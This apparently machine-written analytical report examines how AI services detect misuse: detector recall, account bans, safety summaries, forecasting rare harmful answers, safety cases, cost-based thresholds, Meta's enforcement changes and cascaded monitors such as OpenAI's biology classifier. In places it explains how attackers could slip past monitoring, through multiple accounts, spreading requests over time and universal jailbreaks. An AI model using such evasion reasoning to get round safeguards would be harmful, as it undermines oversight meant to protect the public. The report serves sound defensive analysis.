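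Even within the harder half, the calculation assumes that the detector's chance of missing a message doesn't depend on whether it missed earlier ones. If one miss makes the next more likely, as with the clustered misses described earlier, more people will escape detection than the calculation predicts. To estimate the true rate, a service would have to test its detector on whole message histories from many people.

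### Judging the account

An attacker may also get dangerous help without escaping every flag. Suppose someone sends 100 weapons requests to a detector with 90% recall. The detector will almost certainly flag at least one, but it will miss about 10. If a flag blocks only the flagged message, the attacker benefits from sending more requests.

Acting on the account changes this. If the service bans the person after the third flag, and misses are independent for that person, the average number of missed requests before the ban is:

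3 × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

With bans, the expected number of misses at 90% recall is one-third of a request, instead of 10. For someone whose wording the detector catches only 30% of the time, it is seven. Bans therefore help most against people whose requests the detector already catches fairly often. Opening more accounts undoes much of the benefit, because someone with 30 accounts could again expect about 10 misses at 90% recall.

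An automatic ban would also affect innocent users. At an assumed false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one in 6,500 users who send 100 harmless messages would be wrongly flagged three times if the errors were independent. But the errors wouldn't be independent, since a vaccine researcher might trigger the same detector every day. The expert reviewers that OpenAI uses for biological risks could catch some of these mistakes.

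OpenAI says that if a harmful answer gets past its live detectors, it can still identify the person and respond before severe harm occurs. This argument for account-level detection depends on its claim that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. That claim is plausible for a novice who needs help at many stages, but weaker for an expert who needs only one or two answers, and OpenAI's threat model includes experts.

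OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. The system queued every red-teamer active in that period for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows the process can catch people who attack heavily. But red-teamers try to break the safeguards as often as they can, while a careful attacker might send two harmful requests a week among ordinary questions about coursework. And if the account scan misses the same kinds of messages as the live detector, it will miss the same people.

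Splitting the activity across accounts or AI companies makes detection harder. OpenAI lists the use of multiple accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It has measures to recognize people who return under another account, but doesn't say how often they work. These measures presumably can't connect questions asked on ChatGPT with questions the same person asks a rival company's model.

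Someone could also spread harmless-looking questions over many sessions on a single account. OpenAI considers this risk low because novices gained little in its quiz study. That is weak support, since an hour-long quiz doesn't measure what a patient person could assemble over several months.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI has started carrying some warning signs from one conversation to the next. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

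If someone hints at suicide on Monday and asks about medication on Thursday, the second conversation may seem harmless by itself. If the model has a summary of the first conversation, it can connect the two and answer more carefully. This makes a harmful answer less likely, even if a detector that checks one conversation at a time would still miss the question.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within long single conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, leaving either 40% or 10% of responses unsafe. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so the gain in ordinary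 traffic could differ.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how the model treats a person in later conversations. OpenAI reports that users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

A summary can help only if the system detected the first warning sign, and it probably wouldn't carry over to a new account. The method covers self-harm and harm to others but not biological weapons or cyberattacks, though OpenAI says it may explore those areas later.

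### Forecasting rare harmful answers

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release and see no harmful answers, then find some among the far larger number of prompts in live traffic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each prompt has some probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour. Over *n* prompts:

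chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few prompts can account for most of the risk. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the others have almost no chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. A million prompts would include about ten, and the model would answer about five of them harmfully.

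Jones and colleagues estimate *p* for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line, and extend it to predict the highest scores in a larger sample. A test can therefore reveal a risk even if none of its prompts usually gets a harmful answer.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were less precise: with 1,000 test prompts, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the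 probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of every possible harmful answer.

The method has been tried only on samples up to 1,000 times larger than the test. For a service with billions of messages a day, only the harmful requests count toward that limit. At the weapons prevalence assumed earlier, ChatGPT would receive about 96,000 such requests a year, roughly 100 times as many as in a 1,000-prompt test.

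A more serious objection is that the forecasts assume future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest updating the forecasts with live traffic. That would help with gradual changes, but a new jailbreak could still spread before the forecast was updated.

The forecasts also cover the model's answers but not the detector's misses. Multiplying a forecast by the detector's overall miss rate would assume that the model and the detector fail independently, which Karne's results contradict. A developer could instead run the two together and count only the harmful answers that the detector misses.

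### Safety cases for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a quantitative version for a hypothetical developer.

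They concentrate on novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records how much time each red-teamer needs, rather than the detector's recall. A separate team tests how long it takes to get around identity checks after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total. The model then estimates:

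added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded AI − average chance without AI)

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making an attempt take longer, so that more people give up. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and, without safeguards, could use three a day and finish in 30 days. Now add a detector with 99% recall, and assume that its misses are independent, that the model answers whatever it misses, and that rewording the request for each try takes five minutes. The attacker would need about 100 tries per answer, or 750 hours for all 90. At eight hours a day, this would add 94 days, even without bans.

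The attacker might instead find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request, after 40 hours. The remaining answers would then take almost no extra effort, so the safeguards would delay the attacker by only five days. Recall on ordinary harmful requests could still be 99%. These numbers are all assumptions, but the UK AI Security Institute did find seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI then patched them.

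Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the estimated risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attempts take time. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days.

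Their model makes six simplifying assumptions, and they say that some are false. One is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) casts doubt on this for cyberattacks, since its tentative models suggest that AI can also increase the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Another is that attempts are independent, although one published jailbreak can help many people at once.

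Clymer and colleagues reply that a developer can choose pessimistic values, and that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The reply works better for comparing safeguards than for proving that a risk is below a fixed limit. The estimated harm is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage per success, so a developer can estimate whether a new safeguard would halve the added risk without knowing either number, but would need both to show that fewer than a certain number of people would die.

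This kind of safety case suits weapons much better than self-harm. Clymer and colleagues say such a case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. A person in crisis doesn't need to spend two weeks on an attempt, and slowing down answers doesn't help someone whose warning signs nobody noticed.

Anterola and colleagues start from a limit on harm and work back to the protection needed. They estimate that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Identity checks, refusals and account security also affect exposure, so this target is not equivalent to 98.5% recall. They call the figure illustrative because it depends on their assumptions about attacks and safeguards.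 Checking a real system, they say, would require data on how often people get past its monitoring and identity checks. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit.

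## Stricter thresholds in high-severity categories

Lowering the detector's threshold is the quickest way to miss fewer harmful events, because it only requires changing a setting, not building a new model. The detector then also flags more harmless events, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional harmful event caught.

### The cost-based rule

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the service flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the service lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

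flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. In the simpler version, the threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the service doesn't have to put a figure on the harm of either. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 10,000 times worse, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.0001, and the service should flag a message even if it is 99.98% likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that it can similarly be rational for a bank to decline a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

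The harm a false alarm does depends on what the flag triggers, so one detector can have several thresholds, with a low one for showing a helpline banner and a much higher one for banning a user. As in the residual-harm formula, the harm counted for a miss excludes harm that would have happened anyway.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The rule uses probabilities, but a detector produces scores. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a developer can calculate the threshold directly from how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm if the model is calibrated and there is enough representative data.

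Many detectors rank messages well but give poor probabilities. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, a simple, older type whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. Newer detectors built on language models often write their verdict as text. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), they don't directly output a probability for each class. A developer can derive a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", but this score may not match the real rate of harm.

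Calibration is especially hard to check at scores near 0.0001. By the formula given earlier, estimating a harmful share of one in 10,000 to within 20% takes about 960,000 labels, all on messages with scores in that range. The expected calibration error, a standard summary measure, won't reveal miscalibration at these scores because it groups messages by score and averages the gaps between the scores and the observed rates. If a detector gives a score of 0.0001 to messages that are harmful one time in 1,000, it understates the risk tenfold, but the gap is only 0.0009.

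Another difficulty is that developers often train detectors on data with far more harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the probabilities, which is simplest to write with odds (the chance that a message is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't):

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic ÷ odds of harm in the training data)

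Suppose half of a detector's training examples are harmful and it gives a message a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If one live message in 10,000 is harmful, the probability that this message is harmful, corrected for that rate, is about 1%. If one in 10 million is harmful, as in the earlier weapons example, the corrected probability is about one in 100,000. That is too low to flag the message even if a miss is 10,000 times worse than a false alarm. To justify a flag in that case, the score would have to be above 0.999.

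The correction assumes that only the proportions differ and that live harmful messages look like those in the training data, which isn't true of messages that use a new jailbreak.

A developer can choose a threshold without using probabilities by trying many on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest weighted sum of error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are small detectors that use the internal computations of Google's Gemini model to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the most weight to false alarms on content unrelated to cybersecurity.

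A missed attack can still count for far more than a false alarm when the false-positive rate has the larger weight, because the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, equal weights on the two rates make one miss count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If the false-positive rate has ten times the weight, one miss still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

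### A trade over one billion messages

Suppose a service receives one billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and can choose among three thresholds. All the rates in the table are assumptions.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.01% | 200 | 100,000 | – |
| Strict | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
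| Very strict | 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000,000 | 225,000 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one catches 150 more harmful messages and adds 900,000 false alarms, or 6,000 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the strict threshold is the best of the three, and the very strict one adds far too many false alarms for each extra catch. If it is only 1,000 times as bad, the service should keep the loose threshold.

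A service has to compare the extra catches from a stricter threshold with the extra false alarms, because the average number of false alarms per catch would be misleading. The strict threshold produces about 1,050 false alarms per harmful message caught, which seems acceptable if a miss is 2,000 times worse than a false alarm. But the loose threshold would already catch most of those messages, with 125 false alarms per catch.

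The real cost ratio for weapons is extremely uncertain. In the earlier illustrative calculation, each missed weapons message led to an average of 0.1 deaths if one harmful answer in a million resulted in an attack, and 0.0001 deaths if one in a billion did. With the first figure, the strict threshold would prevent about 15 deaths and cause 900,000 false alarms, which most people would probably accept. With the second, it would prevent 0.015 deaths, or one death for every 60 million false alarms. In that case, the choice depends on whether a false alarm makes someone lose an afternoon's work or wait an extra half-second.

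Lowering the threshold also doesn't reliably catch every important case. Many of the indirect requests in Karne's study got past the detectors even at lower thresholds.

### Recall floors, false-positive budgets and reviewer capacity

Since the costs are so uncertain, services often fix one measurable quantity instead and accept whatever follows for the others.

A service can set a recall floor, the lowest recall it will accept. OpenAI set a floor of 95% for ChatGPT agent's biology detector and measured recall on prompts and answers chosen to represent live traffic, with synthetic labels. OpenAI says its biology safeguards will sometimes block safe uses because it puts recall ahead of precision.

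A recall floor does not limit false alarms, which can become very common on traffic unlike the developer's test data. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a broad dataset. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for the Llama 3.1 probe.

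The same thresholds rarely blocked the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test of excessive refusals, so a developer that relied on XSTest would have missed the problem. Choosing new thresholds on the paired requests still left the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate between 23% and 33%, because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlapped. Language models wrote the pairs and the probes were simple, so commercial detectors may do better. But a recall floor is of little use if a detector can meet it only by blocking nearly everyone working on the subject.

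The reverse approach is to set a false-positive budget, like the 1% limit in Karne's study. This is easy in a rare category, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and the developer can find the right threshold without labelling much of it. But the budget doesn't guarantee any particular recall, which varied widely between Karne's detectors at the same limit.

The shortcut of treating all flags as false alarms also fails in categories where the harm is common. If a service caps its self-harm detector's flags at 0.01% of messages, but 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, recall can't exceed 20% even if every flag is correct.

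When people review every flag, their available time limits how strict the threshold can be. Suppose the billion messages in the table arrive over ten working days and each flag takes five minutes to review. The loose threshold would require about 105 full-time reviewers, and the strict one about 1,040. A service with 200 reviewers couldn't use the strict threshold, however serious the harm.

If a wave of harmful messages arrives and the number of reviewers stays the same, the service has to raise its threshold when it most needs a low one. Growth in ordinary traffic also forces the threshold up, but more slowly. Removing easy cases from the queue can relieve this pressure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using language models to remove posts from review queues when the company is highly confident that they break no rules, which gives reviewers more time for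 the rest. Any harmful post removed this way becomes a miss, so this screening needs its own recall measurements.

### Thresholds that depend on the category, age or account

A service needs different thresholds for different categories because errors do more harm in some than in others. Thresholds can also differ between users. OpenAI applies more restrictive limits to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, in areas such as sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. These limits cover both what the model may say and what other safeguards do, so they aren't just thresholds on a detector's score.

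Age prediction can also be wrong. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult limits, and an adult misclassified as a teenager may be unable to get an answer that is appropriate for adults.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to higher-risk accounts. It rules out most dual-use cybersecurity help (help that could serve either attack or defence), which the standard policy usually allows. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context for these users. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may receive a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then add monitoring, tighten blocking, limit the account's biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it.

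The same cost rule supports stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, because an account's history changes the probability that a new message is harmful. Suppose a certain wording is 100 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. On an ordinary account, where one message in 10 million is harmful, a message with this wording has about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. On an account where earlier activity suggests that one message in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is about 9%. With a threshold of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the service should flag the message only on the suspicious account.

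The weakness is that the history may consist of false alarms. If a detector repeatedly mistakes a vaccine researcher's work for weapons development, the account will look more and more dangerous, and stricter limits will block even more of the researcher's requests. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is coarse in fields where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm.

When an account belongs to a company with thousands of customers, strict treatment could punish all of them for one person's requests. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can restrict that person.

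### Meta's shift towards severe violations

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a rare public example of a large service changing its thresholds. In January 2025, it announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Fortune, 2025). For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

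In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It responded by raising the thresholds of its automated systems, switching off some that made too many errors, and sometimes requiring several layers of review before a removal.

According to Fortune, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objected that the company would now wait for user reports about self-harm and bullying. For teenagers, Meta still acted proactively against the most severe harms and automatically hid other harmful content, including bullying.

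By the end of the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. These figures alone don't show that the detectors became more precise, because Meta was also removing less, and precision stays the same if removals and mistakes both fall by half.

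The first worldwide precision figures came later that year in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which gives more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures suggest a modest improvement over the 80–90% implied by the estimate for December 2024, but that estimate excluded action against large spam attacks and may not be comparable.

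Even good precision leaves many mistakes at this scale. In the news report *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale writes that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

Meta doesn't report recall in these summaries, but it does estimate prevalence, the share of content remaining on its platforms that is prohibited. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories but increased for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

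| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
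| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, but the increase can't all be attributed to the higher thresholds. The reviewers' labels changed in the middle of the period, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. The best evidence that fewer false alarms meant more misses is Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025, since the company had no obvious reason to blame its own policy.

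Bullying on Facebook also rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta never listed self-harm among the categories that had increased. This slightly eases Béjar's concern, but an overall percentage might not show delays in reaching individual people.

The record doesn't show whether Meta got better at catching the severe violations it chose to focus on. Better detection can also reduce misses without loosening the definition of harm. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, and prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

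### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can cut researchers off from the tool for a whole subject. OpenAI tested how GPT-6 Astra responds to biology prompts without its detectors. Unsafe answers to the most severe prompts fell from 5.7% with the previous model to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. If an unsafe answer in biology is even a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the change looks worthwhile, though that also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs.

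The losses under standard access are larger in cybersecurity. Security staff often write a small working exploit, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real before spending time on a fix. With standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of these tasks in OpenAI's test of defensive work. Attackers also write exploits, so a detector that uses only the text has little basis for telling defenders from attackers.

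Stricter thresholds can also harm people in distress. Suppose a self-harm detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and each flag replaces the model's answer with a stock message about helplines. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume and OpenAI's estimated prevalence, the detector would produce about 1.2 million correct flags and 26 million false ones a day. Someone who mentions a bad day and receives a hotline number may feel dismissed and learn to avoid certain words, which would make them harder to help later. A correct flag can have the same effect if the person wanted to talk and received only the stock message.

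OpenAI wants its models to recognize distress and respond to it without needless refusals or judgmental caveats. Sending flagged conversations to a more careful model fits that aim much better than ending them, and it makes a low threshold easier to defend.

False alarms can also expose private conversations to reviewers, and sometimes to people outside the company. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announces that parents who use Instagram's supervision tools will be told if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, and will get expert advice on how to approach the subject. A correct alert could save a life. But if the teenager was writing a story or asking how to support a friend, a false alert reveals a private conversation and may discourage them from asking again. The mistake is more serious if the parent is part of the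 problem. The threshold for telling a parent should therefore be higher than for showing the teenager a helpline.

### Vetted access for biology and security work

One way to reduce these problems is to identify people with a legitimate need and give them looser limits. A vetted user's request is less likely to be harmful, and a false alarm does more damage because it interrupts valuable work. Under the cost rule, both are reasons to raise the threshold for that user.

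OpenAI runs separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it vets organizations by looking at the institution, the intended use and the arrangements for accountability and monitoring. For cybersecurity, organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Members must also turn on stronger account security to use the more permissive configuration, called Daybreak Blue.

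| Cybersecurity task | Completed by Astra, standard access | Completed by Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorized test attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

On a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. The programme therefore allows particular kinds of defensive work and leaves most other limits in place. Vetted biology users are likewise still monitored and can't get help in the highest-risk categories.

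Vetting has its own misses and false alarms. An attacker might steal a trusted account or work inside an approved organization, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model. An honest student or independent biologist, meanwhile, may not belong to a qualifying organization. OpenAI also restricts cyber access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk, which will exclude some legitimate defenders.

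Better training data could help people who can't get vetted. When Schwarz trained detectors directly on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, the detectors could again tell the two apart in all three models tested. This reduces false alarms without lowering recall, which changing the threshold can't do. But defenders and attackers sometimes send identical requests, and only information about the person or the purpose can separate those.

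Vetted access has no real equivalent for self-harm, because a service can't certify that a user will never be in crisis the way it can check that someone works in a virology laboratory.

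## Two detectors in sequence

Lowering one detector's threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a stronger one checks only what the first one flags. This can reach the same recall with far fewer false alarms, using much less compute than running the stronger detector on all traffic. However, the stronger detector cannot catch harmful events that the first one misses.

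### When both stages must agree

In the simplest cascade, the service acts on a message only if both stages flag it. Let r₁ be the share of harmful messages that the first stage flags, and r₂ the share of those flagged messages that the second stage also flags. Let f₁ and f₂ be the same shares for harmless messages. Then:

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂

false-positive rate of the cascade = f₁ × f₂

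Since r₂ can't be more than 100%, the cascade's recall can't be higher than r₁. A better second stage removes more false alarms and loses fewer of the harmful messages it receives, but it can't recover those the first stage missed.

The service in the earlier example handles one billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose the first stage runs at the "very strict" threshold, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the second stage flags 96% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

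| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the service | 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| Escalated by the first stage | 990 | about 10 million |
| Flagged by both stages | about 950 | about 100,000 |

At the rates assumed earlier, a single detector raises a million false alarms while catching 950 harmful messages. The cascade catches the same number with 100,000 false alarms. It misses about 50 harmful messages, 10 at the first stage and 40 at the second.

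An operator has to measure r₂ on messages that the first stage has flagged, because separate tests of the two detectors don't determine the cascade's recall. Suppose each detector catches 80% of harmful messages when tested alone. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 64%. If they miss exactly the same messages, it catches 80%, because the second stage misses no additional ones. If they never miss the same message, it catches only 60%.

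The same applies to false positives, where multiplying the two stages' separate rates usually makes the cascade look better than it is. The second stage is more likely to wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's message that the first stage wrongly flagged than an ordinary harmless message. Suppose the second stage wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless messages, but 5% of the harmless messages that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 1% of harmless messages, multiplying the separate rates would predict 10,000 false alarms per billion harmless messages, but the service would get 500,000.

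### When either detector may flag

A service can also act when either detector flags a message. A harmful message then escapes only if both detectors miss it, so if the misses are independent:

miss rate = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

Two detectors with 80% recall would together miss only 4%. If the misses are correlated, with a correlation of ρ, and m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, the share that both miss is:

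m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

The table applies this to two detectors with an assumed recall of 80% each.

| Correlation between misses | Recall if both must flag | Recall if either may flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 91.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.6% | 86.4% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 80% | 80% |

If two detectors tend to miss the same harmful messages, a system that requires both to flag a message has higher recall than it would if their misses were independent, and a system that requires only one flag has lower recall. The detectors therefore need to miss different messages if the second is meant to catch what the first misses, but not if it is only meant to filter out false alarms.

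Letting either detector flag also roughly adds their false-positive rates, which is what held back Karne's pairs.

### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs c₁ per message and the second costs c₂, the average cost is:

cost per message = c₁ + share escalated × c₂

When harmful messages are rare, nearly all escalated messages are harmless, so the share escalated is close to the first stage's false-positive rate, about 1% in the example above. If the first stage uses a fiftieth as much compute per message as the second, the cascade uses about 3% of the compute needed to run the second stage on every message, with 2% for the first stage and 1% for the second.

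By contrast, if either detector can flag an input on its own, the service must run the second one on everything the first doesn't flag, which is nearly all traffic. This is practical only when both detectors need little compute.

Escalation also makes a first-stage false alarm less harmful. If the first stage blocked messages itself, each of its 10 million false alarms would interrupt somebody. In the cascade, most of them cause only a short delay and some extra computing. Suppose a wrongful block is 1,000 times as bad as one extra check. The second stage still wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages it receives, so a first-stage false alarm is on average 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 times as bad as a wrongful block. Under the cost-based rule, the first stage's threshold could then be about 90 times lower than if it acted alone.

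How far to lower the first stage's threshold depends on how much compute each stage uses. If the first stage uses a third as much compute per input as the second, escalating 10% of inputs instead of 5% raises total compute by only 13%. If the first stage uses almost none, the same change nearly doubles the total.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The monitor that OpenAI built for ChatGPT agent in 2025 is a cascade of this kind. A topic detector passes content it flags as biology to a reasoning model, which classifies the response using OpenAI's categories of biological threats. The category determines whether the user may see the response. The classification distinguishes weaponization, high-risk dual-use help (such as modifying a self-replicating agent) and low-risk general explanations.

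OpenAI's two recall figures, 96.0% for the topic detector and 83.8% for the reasoning model, multiply to 80.4%. If both figures applied to the same 1,000 harmful messages, the topic detector would miss 40 and the reasoning model another 156.

That result is a useful illustration, not an estimate of how much the monitor catches in live traffic. The 96.0% covers biology of every kind, and requests for help with a pathogen may be easier to recognize as biology than the average biology question, or harder if the sender has disguised them. The 83.8% comes from a deliberately difficult test, so the reasoning model should do better on plainer requests. The formula also requires a rate measured only on content that the topic detector had passed, and OpenAI didn't measure the 83.8% that way.

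The monitor also has more than one chance to flag each exchange, since a request that doesn't look like biology may still produce an answer that does. Recall for a whole exchange could therefore be higher than recall for any single part of it.

The cascade's precision is the share of its final flags that are correct, which equals the second stage's precision on the traffic it receives. It can't be calculated by multiplying the topic detector's precision (73.7%) by the reasoning model's (64.7%). Most of the topic detector's mistakes involve content unrelated to biology, which a reasoning model should clear easily.

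With these figures, a perfect topic detector would raise the cascade's recall from 80.4% to 83.8%, while a perfect reasoning model would raise it to 96.0%. If the true figures were similar, OpenAI could raise recall far more by improving the reasoning model.

### Activation classifiers in GPT-6 Astra

Since then, OpenAI has added classifiers that read the main model's internal computations, or "activations". According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, these classifiers are new for two models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also uses them in GPT-6 Astra. It has to train them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

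One of their two jobs in Astra is to interrupt answers in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text reaching the user and runs a separate check for harmful content. It then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. For most false alarms, the user would notice only a pause.

The other job is to help sort all conversations by topic. Astra's first tier combines topic detectors based on activations with an updated version of the older topic detector, and covers both biology and chemistry and cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, the system escalates it to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the detectors Karne tested. The first tier therefore follows the "either may flag" rule, while a block still requires the second tier to agree:

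recall = (1 − share that every first-tier detector misses) × r₂

Suppose two topic detectors each have 96% recall. If their misses were independent, only 0.16% of relevant content would get past both, instead of 4%. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, about 2.1% would, so the second detector would only about halve the misses. Either way, adding topic detectors can't raise the whole cascade's recall above r₂.

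OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately to keep the model and the monitor from failing together. This doesn't show whether the topic detectors and the reasoning model make errors independently, and topic detectors that look for the same subjects may well have overlapping errors.

For Astra, OpenAI runs its difficult test cases through both tiers together. This is better than multiplying two separate results, because the second tier judges what the first passes on. The result still doesn't measure recall on live traffic.

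### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

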